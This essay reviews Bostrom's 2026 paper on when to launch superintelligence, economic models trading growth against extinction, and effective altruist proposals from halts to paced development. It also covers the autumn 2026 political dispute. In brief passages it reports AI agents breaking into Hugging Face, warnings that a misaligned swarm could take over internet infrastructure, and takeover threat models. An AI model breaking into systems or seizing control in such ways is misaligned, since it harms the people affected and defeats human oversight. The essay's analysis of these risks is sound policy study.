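In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom works out the person-affecting view in detail. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die, since everyone alive today will die within a few decades without some breakthrough. People who want to stop AI often compare it to Russian roulette instead.

In his simplest model, humanity either launches superintelligence now or never builds it. People have an average of 40 years left without it. A successful launch gives everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

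(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true if *x* is below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

The next model lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk. The waits that maximise life expectancy include:

| Risk removed by each year of research | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of what remains | None | None | None | 31 years |
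| 10% of what remains | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% of what remains | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |

Bostrom's table gives 14.3 years for the top right-hand entry, but a reader who reran the model found that this was a mistake. The longest waits come when research moves at a moderate speed, because very slow research makes waiting pointless unless the risk is extreme, and very fast research soon makes further waiting unnecessary.

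Bostrom then discounts future years by 3% a year and assumes that life after superintelligence is twice as good and that extra years are worth less to someone who already has many. Under these assumptions, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, people should wait 8.4 years before launching a system, which would then have a 21% chance of killing everyone.

He also thinks safety research will go fastest just after AGI exists, because researchers will be able to study the real system and get its help. In one of his scenarios, where AGI is five years away and the risk starts at 20%, people should pause for about nine months after it arrives. If they could also make AGI arrive sooner, they should do so and launch about 3.7 years earlier than otherwise. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Regular safety tests would work better than any fixed launch date, since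 people could launch early after good results and wait after bad ones, provided that those in charge were willing to act on the results.

People who are old, ill or poor have the most to gain from an early launch and the least to lose, so giving extra weight to the worst off shortens the wait. A treatment for ageing developed without AGI would lengthen it, because waiting would then do people less harm.

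Bostrom says that the paper leaves out future generations, digital minds and several stranger considerations, and that its analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. He also lists ways a pause could go wrong, such as moving research to less careful countries or into military projects. Some of these are reasons to design a pause well rather than to reject one.

He gives too little attention to his assumption that 2.5% of people die each year, which he makes to get an average of 40 remaining years from a constant death rate. The real figure is 0.75%. It will rise as the people now alive get older, but far fewer people would die during a short delay than his model implies. With an initial risk of 20% that falls by a tenth a year, his simple formula gives a wait of eight months at his death rate and almost nine years at a death rate of 1%. The case for launching quickly at moderate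 levels of risk is therefore much weaker than his tables suggest, even if only people alive today count.

### How people reacted

Exame's *‘Todos morrem mesmo’* (2026), a Brazilian news report, presents the paper as a change of direction by the godfather of the doomers. Bostrom described himself to Wired as a worried optimist. He has changed his emphasis, but the basic argument for speed was already in the 2003 article. He also says that, all things considered, he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view.

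Many people who worry about AI disliked the paper. Zvi Mowshowitz called it "highly disappointing" in his newsletter *AI #156 Part 2*, under the heading "A Very Bad Paper". In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström admires Bostrom but reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

The most detailed exchange took place on LessWrong, where Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* and answered some of the criticism. Oliver Habryka, who runs the site, objected to starting from a view on which human extinction doesn't matter as long as everyone alive is content. He thought practically any politician would call it a catastrophe if everybody became infertile but lived happily until they died. He also pointed out that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have gambled everything on slim hopes of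 immortality.

Bostrom replied that philosophers often work out what follows from a view they don't fully accept, and that this one could be part of a more plausible whole. He also thought governments act more as if they serve their current citizens than as if they serve all possible future people equally. He is probably right about governments, but Habryka's argument only requires them to care somewhat about whether humanity continues, as nearly everyone does.

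Even a little concern of this kind makes the recommended wait much longer. Another reader supposed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. With a 20% initial risk and 10% annual progress, the wait grows from eight months to 11 years, by which time the risk has fallen to about 6%. Those who made the sacrifice could still expect to live for 1,008 years instead of 1,120. Bostrom's simple model therefore recommends speed only to people who would refuse such a small sacrifice to make their descendants safer.

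Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, made the related criticism that a count of healthy years leaves out the wishes of people alive today for their children to have happy lives and for the world not to end. Bostrom answered that he does consider families, and that concern for grandchildren, which favours waiting, is roughly balanced by concern for elderly parents, which favours speed. He deferred analysis of the wish for the world not to end. It is hard to see how a paper about what existing people want from AI can guide a decision without considering that wish.

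The model also treats death as the worst outcome. Several readers worried that whoever controlled a perfectly obedient superintelligence might use it to dominate everyone else indefinitely, and a life expectancy of 1,400 years would make that worse. If such futures are at all likely, people alive today also have a selfish reason to be patient.

Another reader noticed a footnote in which Bostrom says that P(doom) can stand for the expected share of people killed. An even chance that AI kills everyone is then no worse, in the simple model, than a certainty that it kills half of humanity and rescues the rest. Yet most people would be horrified by a plan to kill half the world so that the other half could live for centuries. Bostrom responded that the model only identifies when life expectancy rises, and that this doesn't make a 97% risk "acceptable". The clarification is fair, though he had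 titled the table of results "Acceptable AI-risk". He also thought there might be a moral difference between killing people by lottery and allowing technology to progress.

### Growth against extinction

Economists have asked a similar question about wealth. Bostrom summarises "The A.I. Dilemma" (2024), in which Charles Jones considers a utilitarian planner who must decide when to switch off an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. Jones found that the best time to do so depends heavily on how quickly the value of extra income falls as people get richer.

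A simplified calculation of this kind shows why. Suppose the AI raises incomes by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. When the planner switches it off, growth and risk both stop, and people keep what they have gained. At the start, people value a year of life at six times their annual income. Running the AI for another year is worthwhile as long as they value a 10% rise in income more than avoiding a 1% chance of being killed, which holds until they value a year of life at ten times their income.

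| Value of each doubling of income | Time before switching off | Rise in income | Total extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same as the one before | 40 years | 55-fold | 33% |
| Half the one before | 4.5 years | 57% | 4.4% |
| A quarter of the one before | 2.4 years | 27% | 2.4% |

All three planners face the same technology, but the first accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction and the third accepts about one in 40. They disagree about how much good it does to make already comfortable people much richer, not about AI, so better forecasts of AI wouldn't settle the disagreement.

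Jones also found that the planner should tolerate much more risk if AI reduces ordinary deaths. Extra money matters less to people as they get richer, but they may want another healthy decade as much as ever. Bostrom reaches such high figures because his model is about years of life. If AI offered mainly cheaper goods and better entertainment, few people would accept even a 5% chance of extinction. If it could cure ageing, some would accept a much higher chance, and someone with a terminal illness might accept almost any risk.

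Growth can also affect safety. In earlier work Jones argued that people spend a larger share of their income on protecting life as they get richer, which can make it right to hold back dangerous innovation. In 2020 Leopold Aschenbrenner argued instead that faster growth might improve humanity's long-run chances of survival, even if the risk rises at first. In his view, humanity may now be advanced enough to build weapons that could destroy it but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection, and faster growth would get it through this period sooner. His argument works only if enough of the new wealth goes into safety quickly, and AI might create dangers faster than anybody pays to prevent them.

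### Could the future justify any sacrifice?

Bostrom's 2003 numbers raise a different worry, that comparing outcomes by expected lives could seem to justify letting billions of people suffer or die for an almost imperceptible improvement in humanity's chances. Even his cautious estimate is that 10²³ people could live in the supercluster, so cutting the risk of extinction by one part in a trillion would be worth 100 billion lives in expectation, more than ten times the number of people now alive. One reader who defended the 2026 paper complained that longtermist reasoning turns living people into "a rounding error", and called this a ghastly moral view.

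One reply is that people can care enormously about the future and still think that nobody may do certain things for its sake, such as murder or fraud. Bostrom addressed his conclusion to utilitarians, and MacAskill's definition of effective altruism doesn't require anyone to be a utilitarian. Such limits rule out the most alarming sacrifices but don't settle the question of delay. On LessWrong, the paper's defender argued that a government that forcibly stops companies from developing cures harms patients, just as a gunman would by stopping a surgeon from operating. His opponent replied that delayed medical progress is a benefit people fail to receive, and that nobody sues a scientist for retiring a year before she would have found a cure. A legal ban seems closer to the gunman's case. But governments do stop surgeons whose operations would endanger people outside the room, so calling the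 ban a harm doesn't show that it is wrong.

Bostrom suggests treating moral views like members of a parliament, where each view gets votes according to how plausible it is, regardless of how much would be at stake if it were true. The person-affecting view, which focuses on people alive today, would then keep its influence however large the future could be. But there is no agreed way to assign the votes, and someone who gives this view 10% could disagree by decades with someone who gives it 60% about when to launch superintelligence.

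A practical reply is also that nobody can tell whether a policy lowers the risk of extinction by one part in a trillion or raises it by the same amount. Someone who proposes a terrible and certain sacrifice for such a small and doubtful benefit is much more likely to be wrong than right. But this reply doesn't apply to claims of much larger reductions in risk. If a long delay would cut the risk by several percentage points, it could lead to the deaths of millions of people alive today and still be worth it on Bostrom's original argument.

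The case for most AI safety work doesn't depend on these enormous numbers. With more than eight billion people alive, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves over 80 million in expectation, which would justify a great deal of research and some delay even if no one else were ever born. The 32-year delay that Binder's approach recommended for a 20% risk is harder to defend if only people alive today count. At today's death rate, more than a fifth of them would die before the launch, and the true share would be higher because they are aging. For them as a group, the wait would do more harm than good, even though it would remove nearly all of the risk. Anyone who supports a delay that long must be giving weight to the interests of people not yet born.

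## What do effective altruists want done about advanced AI?

Most effective altruists who work on AI want people to build advanced AI eventually, but more carefully than companies are building it now. An Economist editorial in the Hindustan Times says leading members of the movement accept that AI may do enormous good but want to slow it down. That description fits many of them, but it leaves out how much they disagree about the right speed. Some of the best-known proposals come from outside the movement's mainstream. MIRI wants a worldwide halt, PauseAI campaigns for a pause, and the forecasting group AI Futures Project and Anthropic's Dario Amodei want a slower pace.

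| Proposal | Supporters include | What it assumes about the risk | What it assumes about the benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| An international halt, possibly for decades | MIRI | Even 10% would be too high, and the true figure is much higher | They can wait |
| A pause | PauseAI | Too high to continue until developers can build the systems safely | They can wait |
| A slower pace with outside checks | AI Futures Project, Amodei | Serious, but extra time can reduce it a lot | Large enough to keep building |
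| Safety work inside AI companies | Karnofsky, Carlsmith | Developers' choices can reduce it | Worth having if developers get safety right |
| Preparation for life after AGI | MacAskill, Forethought | Survival is likely enough to plan for | They depend on who holds power and how people use it |

### From a halt to a slower pace

MIRI has drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computer operations and require approval and monitoring for any above 10²². DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the 10²⁴ limit to train. Governments would track down existing AI chips, and nobody could keep more than about $500,000 worth of them outside monitored buildings.

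The treaty would also restrict research, which Scher and colleagues admit is normally a bad idea. They think it is necessary because better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability to about a third each year. At that rate, a model that now takes 10²⁴ operations would take about 4 × 10²¹ in five years, too few for the treaty to require monitoring.

Although MIRI thinks catastrophe is close to certain without a halt, Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify one. Whether 10% justifies a halt of several decades depends on whose lives count. If only people alive today matter, and superintelligence would end ageing if it went well, then at today's death rate, completely removing a 10% risk would justify waiting at most 14 years, and removing a 25% risk at most 38. Someone who puts the risk at 10% therefore needs to give weight to future generations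 to support a very long halt, though the case is much easier to make at MIRI's own estimate.

The treaty's halt could be temporary, as the word "premature" in the treaty's title suggests. Governments might lift it once alignment researchers had spent years solving problems successfully and had agreed on methods that work for superintelligence. Meanwhile, people could keep using today's models and developing specialised systems such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues accept that the treaty would delay benefits, end America's lead in AI and create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. They reply that on the present course, between one and ten people might end up controlling an obedient superintelligence. This is a good reason to worry about the present course, but it doesn't show that a body with decades of authority over chips and researchers would be easy to keep in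 check.

PauseAI, founded in 2023, wants an international pause on training the most powerful general-purpose systems until developers can build them safely and under democratic control. Such a pause could last as long as MIRI's halt. The idea also has some support at the centre of the movement. One respondent to the February 2026 summit survey wanted to add a category for a slowdown, pause or moratorium and give it "much more" effort. The respondent agreed that a pause would be very hard to achieve but thought the alternatives looked fragile. The organisers didn't ask everyone about it, so it is unknown how many agreed.

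AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* sets out four ways for the American government to slow companies down:

1. Stop them improving their best models for a while, for example by making them spend all their computing power on serving customers.
2. Make them spend at least 70% of it on customers and 25% on safety research, with the results and most of the code made public, which would leave 5% for making AI more capable.
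3. Let them use AI to help with AI research only if that AI finished training at least nine months earlier.
4. Set a limit on the existential risk each company may create per month, and have outside assessors with access like an employee's estimate it.

The group prefers the fourth option if a government can run it well, because it slows companies down only when they are doing something dangerous. A company that chose a safer but less efficient design could move faster. But companies would pressure the assessors, and a government could use the limit to punish a firm it disliked.

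AI Futures Project gives an illustrative example in which the chance of an irreversible AI takeover is 75% at full speed. The monthly limit reduces this to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. Three companies could each create a risk of roughly 1% a month, which would add up to 40% in about 17 months. The group points out that American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. Someone who found the example's numbers plausible would have good reason to prefer a treaty with China, and the group wants its rules to become international as soon as possible. It says the real goal is a flourishing future without an existential catastrophe.

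### What the summit's leaders wanted more of

The median respondent to the summit survey gave a 25% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment. Respondents also rated areas by whether people working on these risks should put less or more effort into them, from −2 for "much less" to +2 for "much more".

| Area | Average rating |
|---|---|
| AI-enabled human takeover | +0.78 |
| Better futures | +0.51 |
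| Misaligned AI takeover | −0.14 |

Forty-three of the 59 respondents (73%) wanted more effort to prevent AI-enabled human takeover. One respondent explained that national security agencies would probably deal with AI-enabled bioterrorism themselves, but might help to create an authoritarian state.

The negative rating for misaligned takeover came almost entirely from people who expect AGI later. Respondents who gave AGI an even chance of arriving by 2032 leaned towards more effort, and those who gave a later date leaned clearly towards less. The organisers didn't report why. One plausible reason is that someone who expects AGI in 2029 thinks there is hardly any time left to learn how to control it, while someone who expects it in 2040 can hope that companies will do much of that work. The second person may then see more value in problems that companies have little reason to solve, such as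 the companies' own power.

The summit leaders' average rating for misalignment, −0.14, is close to "about the same as now", and misalignment already gets a lot of their attention, so the rating doesn't show that they have stopped worrying about it. A commenter also suspected that people had read the question in different ways. Some seemed to want more of everything, while others probably assumed a fixed total and had to mark some areas down to mark others up. One respondent wrote that all the areas deserved far more support, so their answers mostly reflected which ones were most neglected. Memos promoting work on human takeover, which the commenter complained about, may also have raised that area's rating.

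Respondents could also choose up to three fields that they thought most needed significantly more resources. Only 15% chose technical safety research, which came tenth of 14. The leading choices were advocacy, policy and governance, advocacy aimed at companies, and relations between China and the United States. Respondents who chose these seem to think that inaction by governments and companies is now a bigger obstacle than a shortage of research, or at least a more neglected one.

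These priorities would make little sense if the respondents were nearly certain of doom. A dictator can use AI to seize power only if the AI obeys, so anyone as pessimistic about alignment as Yudkowsky would consider work on preventing human takeover a distraction. Work on better futures is also pointless unless there is a fair chance of having a future. The respondents think catastrophe is a serious possibility, but they are also preparing for a world in which people avoid it.

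### Taking on the whole transition

In October 2025, William MacAskill proposed that effective altruism go further and take on the whole transition to a society with AGI, rather than fade away or return to its older causes. Besides alignment, this work would include preventing power grabs, deciding what rights digital minds should have, and stopping humans from gradually losing influence as AI takes over more of the economy.

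His proposal fits his view that humanity will probably survive but could easily waste most of what it might achieve. There is also a practical argument for it. Technical safety research has become a profession that people can join without any interest in effective altruism, but few people are paid to ask whether an AI system could deserve a vote. The movement has long taken strange moral questions seriously, so it may have more to add on questions like that.

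80,000 Hours made AI its focus in 2025. Some of its staff still want it to also teach effective altruism, because they think people working on AI will have to keep changing their plans and resist the money and status the industry offers. Critics inside the movement doubt that effective altruists are resisting those temptations well. One called effective altruist AI safety a talent programme for Anthropic, and wanted a return to work that is unglamorous but right. Someone who has worked on some of the least glamorous AI safety projects replied that effective altruists made up over 80% of the people on those projects, but usually seemed to be less than a quarter of the trust and safety teams at the leading companies. Both were giving personal impressions.

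People who favour global health or animal welfare have a different objection. A donor who buys bednets can estimate fairly well how many children they will save, but nobody can be as confident that a paper on the rights of digital minds will help anyone. Animals on factory farms are suffering now and have few other advocates, whereas AI already has the attention of governments and some of the world's richest companies. The Economist editorial in the Hindustan Times warns that, in crude moral arithmetic, even a small chance of extinction outweighs the needs of poor people alive today. It also questions whether anyone can do such calculations reliably when they involve trillions of future people.

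The objection about evidence is strong, and it applies more to work on better futures than to preventing extinction, where at least the goal is clear. But the causes compete less for money than this suggests. Attendees at the summit broadly agreed that AI safety is short of talented people, not funding. If they are right, a donor who gives to bednets isn't holding AI safety back much. The causes compete mainly for people, and older causes do lose out, because a careers service that concentrates on AI will send fewer graduates to work on malaria or chicken welfare.

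### Pacing the frontier

In late July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) says that AI could help create "a dramatically better future", but that this isn't guaranteed. It warns that AI may soon automate AI research and that its capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to control them. Because no company or country wants to slow down alone, the letter asks the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to control the pace of automated AI research.

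The open letter from frontier lab employees asks for the ability to slow down later, not for a slower pace now, as Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. That helped people with very different views sign it. In a personal comment, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race" that humanity must slow down to survive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. He signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis.

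The signatories included Amodei and four other Anthropic founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's chief AI scientist Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the aim in company statements, as Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. The list shows that support for being able to slow AI down reaches well beyond the movement, though it gives signatories' employers and doesn't record which of them are effective altruists.

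The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, a hostile investigation by a student newspaper, argues that the movement was behind the letter. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise it. The Review reports that one of Guidelight's leaders had spoken at an effective altruism conference and worked for a grantmaker linked to the movement, and that Encode AI receives money from funders close to it. These connections are real, and people close to effective altruism may well have helped the letter happen, but the connections don't explain why senior scientists at rival companies agreed with it. Some of the links are also weak, such as another Guidelight leader's former job at the Roots of Progress Institute, which promotes technological progress. The Review also wrongly describes the letter as calling for a slowdown.

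In September, Amodei (2026) called for companies to improve their models more slowly in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease for which doctors found a cure a few years later. But he says he became convinced that a slower pace is necessary because AI is increasingly helping to build its successors, and because the Hugging Face attack showed what a misaligned swarm of agents might do. He worries that within 6–12 months, a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

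His plan has three steps. First, companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with access like an employee's. Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what its rivals did. Then companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from governments where the law hinders such agreements. Finally, democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments such as China's.

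Amodei says an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers couldn't have learned much about dangerous models from the weak ones of that time. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. His position resembles Bostrom's advice to move quickly at first and slow down near the end. It also assumes that what researchers learn from today's models will apply to much stronger ones, which Yudkowsky doubts.

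In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He wants a law requiring risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, limits on how far AI can improve itself without human involvement, and slower development at the frontier. He objects to treating catastrophe as having a fixed probability, because he thinks good choices can make the risk very small. Scher and colleagues quote him as putting the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10–25%. That estimate is consistent with his objection if it accounts for the choices people will probably make, not only the best ones available.

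Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with the first essay and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, while Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support, but President Trump rejected a slowdown, according to the blogger Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. None of these supporters speaks for effective altruism. Amodei says he isn't part of it, and Altman fell out with the movement after OpenAI board members with ties to it tried to remove him in 2023.

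Some readers took the essay for marketing because Anthropic was preparing to go public. The company does have an interest in looking responsible. But Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, points out that the leaders of AI companies were giving the same warnings before they had companies. Amodei was working on AI risks as early as 2016, five years before Anthropic existed.

The people most opposed to slowing down AI hope for many of the same things as effective altruists. KBIA's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) describes "effective accelerationists", who expect AI to advance medicine, raise living standards and take over dangerous work. They conclude that any restriction delays these benefits. Effective altruists who share those hopes but want a slower pace differ from them mainly in how likely they think an AI catastrophe is and how much they think extra time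 would help.

### Did the movement speed AI up?

The Economist editorial in the Hindustan Times says effective altruists helped to start OpenAI and Anthropic because they believed that people who understood the dangers should control the technology. It argues that they probably made AI advance faster by adding competitors.

The charge fits Anthropic better than OpenAI. Musk helped create OpenAI in 2015 to guard against the threat he thought AI posed, as AFP's *Effective Altruism* recounts, but he wasn't an effective altruist. The movement's clearest contribution to OpenAI came in 2017, when Open Philanthropy gave it $30 million and Karnofsky joined its board. Anthropic has had closer ties to the movement from the start. Daniela Amodei co-founded it, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur and effective altruist who later went to prison for fraud, was an early investor. Both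 companies now sell some of the most capable AI systems in the world, so their existence has very likely increased the pressure on everyone else.

Dario Amodei defends Anthropic's strategy by arguing that a careful company can start a "race to the top", in which other companies copy its safety methods and also have to compete with it for staff. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies soon become much more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for a company in the lead, and that leading "also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic has made many mistakes but that its record supports the strategy.

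Some evidence supports him. On the day his essay was published, OpenAI promised to admit outside evaluators, and later in September six technology companies signed a White House accord calling for similar steps. But he is judging his own company, and nobody can observe how AI would have developed without it. By his own account, Anthropic's agents have also caused incidents, though less severe ones than OpenAI's.

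As a rough calculation, suppose Anthropic has brought dangerous AI forward by a year, the risk is 25%, and an extra year of safety research would have removed a tenth of it. Anthropic then makes the world safer only if its influence cuts the risk across the whole industry to below 22.5%. A reduction of that size is conceivable, but it is a lot to expect from setting a good example. If Anthropic brought dangerous AI forward by only a few months, the reduction needed would be much smaller.

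If Amodei is right that extra time was nearly useless while models were weak, speeding up that period did little harm to safety research. It may still have done harm in other ways, because governments, unlike researchers, didn't need powerful models to start writing laws and building international agreements. Whatever time the industry saved before 2023 would be useful to governments now.

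## Are critics right to call effective altruism a doomsday movement?

Critics are right that effective altruists have done much to spread the fear that AI could wipe out humanity, but most of the movement's leading figures don't expect that to happen. The dispute became political in September 2026, when Trump administration officials blamed effective altruism for a series of warnings from people at AI companies. They and their allies accused effective altruists of thinking doom is certain, opposing AI, exaggerating its dangers for money or power, and running a cult. Some of these charges are much better supported than others. Critics on the left, by contrast, object as much to the movement's hopes for AI as to its fears.

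### The dispute of autumn 2026

The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, were "gambling with our lives", and that the people developing AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The post drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*.

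The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, quotes Hubinger as adding that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Later that week Dario Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace.

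President Trump rejected the warnings, telling Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, on 14 September that "the whole thing is a hoax" (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). At about the same time, the Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Emil Michael, an under secretary there, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump, said that organisations linked to effective altruism belonged to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" whose regulations could handicap the United States.

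Peter Singer, whose 1972 article helped inspire the movement, at first took the department's post for satire. In his reply to the attacks, *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, he says that Michael's interview on 15 September seems to have been the first public attempt to blame effective altruism for Amodei's essay. Gold (2026) reports in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* that by 17 September the administration was running a meme campaign that cast effective altruists as the enemy.

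A week later, *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) described a memo that had begun to circulate in the White House. AFP later called it a White House memo, but it was written by a political adviser to Trump who doesn't work there. The adviser claimed that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and named Dario and Daniela Amodei among those who built the movement's network. Singer gives the memo's title as, roughly, "Effective Altruism: Opposition Research File". Campaigns collect opposition research to damage an opponent, so readers shouldn't expect the memo to be balanced.

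### Do effective altruists think doom is certain?

Neither Jacob Coxon nor Evan Hubinger, whose posts started the dispute, said that AI would end in doom. Coxon wrote that AI "could" kill everyone. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that he told CNN current models pose no risk of extinction, but that he feared a system that improves itself faster than people can supervise it. He also said he was optimistic that companies and countries could coordinate. In Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, Hubinger says that the risk from present models is low but that he is worried about superintelligence.

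Some of Coxon's other remarks are easy to mistake for predictions of when the world will end. For example, he told Wired that his former colleagues at Anthropic called the next year or two "crunch time for humanity". He was describing when they thought AI companies would decide humanity's fate, which could turn out well or badly.

Hubinger's "more than 10%" shows how people can mistake a probability for a prediction. If the risk were exactly 10% and spread evenly over the decade, it would be about 1% a year. Someone who believed this would expect any given year to pass without a catastrophe, and would see a 90% chance of the whole decade doing so. But a listener who hears "AI will kill us all within ten years" will think the forecaster looks more foolish with each uneventful year.

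The listener isn't entirely unreasonable. If an engineer says there is a one-in-ten chance that a block of flats will collapse, the residents will move out just as quickly as they would at nine in ten. Hubinger clearly meant that the risk is unacceptable, and people who took him to be very alarmed understood him well. They were wrong only if they concluded that he thinks extinction is the likely outcome. Effective altruists who publish such numbers can't complain much if more people hear about their alarm than about the percentage.

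The word "doomer" adds to the confusion. The EA Forum post that sorted experts into camps uses it only for people who think catastrophe is close to inevitable, while Trump's allies apply it to almost anyone who wants AI to slow down. By the broader definition, most effective altruists who work on AI are doomers, but this shows only that they are worried.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom The New Republic calls a figurehead of effective altruism, is nearly certain that AGI will end in doom. Critics understandably count him as part of the movement because of his intellectual influence. But MacAskill and Ord, who founded the movement, reject his view and give far lower probabilities, which critics need to explain if they treat his view as the movement's.

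Coxon and Hubinger were also speaking as people who build AI, and neither presented his view as the movement's. Effective altruists are partly responsible for how seriously people at these companies take the danger. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher who attended an effective altruism conference in New York in October, told AFP that nobody would take the issue very seriously today without the movement's pioneers. That is probably an exaggeration, since Alan Turing was warning about intelligent machines in the 1950s, as Singer points out. People who work in the field also form their own opinions. Hubinger's 10% matches the median answer in a survey of AI researchers, though their question was broader and had no deadline.

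### Are they against AI?

People who say effective altruists oppose AI mostly cite the calls to slow it down. Many effective altruists do want that, and some support a pause. Coxon, who may or may not consider himself part of the movement, said that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models. If such a ban bound only American companies, China could catch up, which the administration says it is worried about. Critics would be right to say that many effective altruists want governments to restrict the most advanced AI for years.

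The movement gave $30 million to OpenAI and supplied many of Anthropic's early staff and funders, which a movement opposed to AI would hardly have done. The Economist editorial in the Hindustan Times criticises effective altruists for speeding AI up, while the administration criticises them for trying to stop it. Both complaints are partly true, because many effective altruists thought careful people should build AI first and now want everyone to build it more slowly. That may be a bad strategy, but only people who want someone to build AI would adopt it.

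In a March Ipsos poll cited by Singer, 66% of American adults agreed that AI development should slow down, so the movement is in touch with mainstream America on this issue. The administration's allies nonetheless present the wish to slow down as a fringe opinion, and the memo portrayed the movement as out of touch. Concern about AI also extends beyond Trump's opponents. In May, Sacks persuaded Trump to drop an executive order that would have tightened oversight of new models. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, then began meeting almost daily with officials worried about the lack of safeguards, according to The Daily Beast's *Major White House Split Leaks as Aides Freak Out*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. They eventually got Trump to sign a weaker version.

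Some of the conservative opposition to AI is connected to effective altruism. Humans First, a campaign that attacks "Big Tech billionaires" for wanting to develop dangerous AI, grew out of a project that the Center for AI Safety set up, with early funding from Open Philanthropy, according to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA*. Voters who like the campaign deserve to know that. But this funding can't explain why two-thirds of American adults want AI to slow down.

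### Do they exaggerate for money?

Dossier's *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant*, a partisan newsletter article, accuses Amodei and his allies of having a financial motive. It says they want an "AI cartel", in which the leading companies would ask for regulation that smaller rivals couldn't afford to comply with, and then share the market.

Regulation can protect leading AI companies by burdening smaller ones more. Suppose new rules cost every AI company $20 million a year. That would be 0.1% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in revenue, but 40% for one with $50 million. The danger is much smaller if the rules apply only to the most advanced developers. New York's RAISE Act, for instance, requires frontier AI companies to publish information about their safety protocols and disclose breaches.

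People close to the movement have money at stake. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune has funded much of its AI safety work, was a major investor in Anthropic's $124 million first funding round in 2021, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*. The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* reports that Anthropic gave $40 million this year to Public First Action, a political group that supports AI regulation. Anthropic's warnings deserve the same caution as those of any company that lobbies about its own industry.

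Coxon is a poor example of someone who profits from fear, though. Anthropic employees have to stay six months before they own any of their stock. He left after four, giving up his equity, and said he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. He did get a huge audience, which some people want more than money, but he also said he was leaving the industry.

It is also unclear whether the warnings are good for business. They made Anthropic a target of the president's allies while it was preparing to sell shares to the public, which Curi and Caputo call a worrisome prospect for investors. A company might gain by suggesting that its product is immensely powerful, but adding that the product may kill its customers, and that nobody knows how to prevent this, would be a strange way to sell it.

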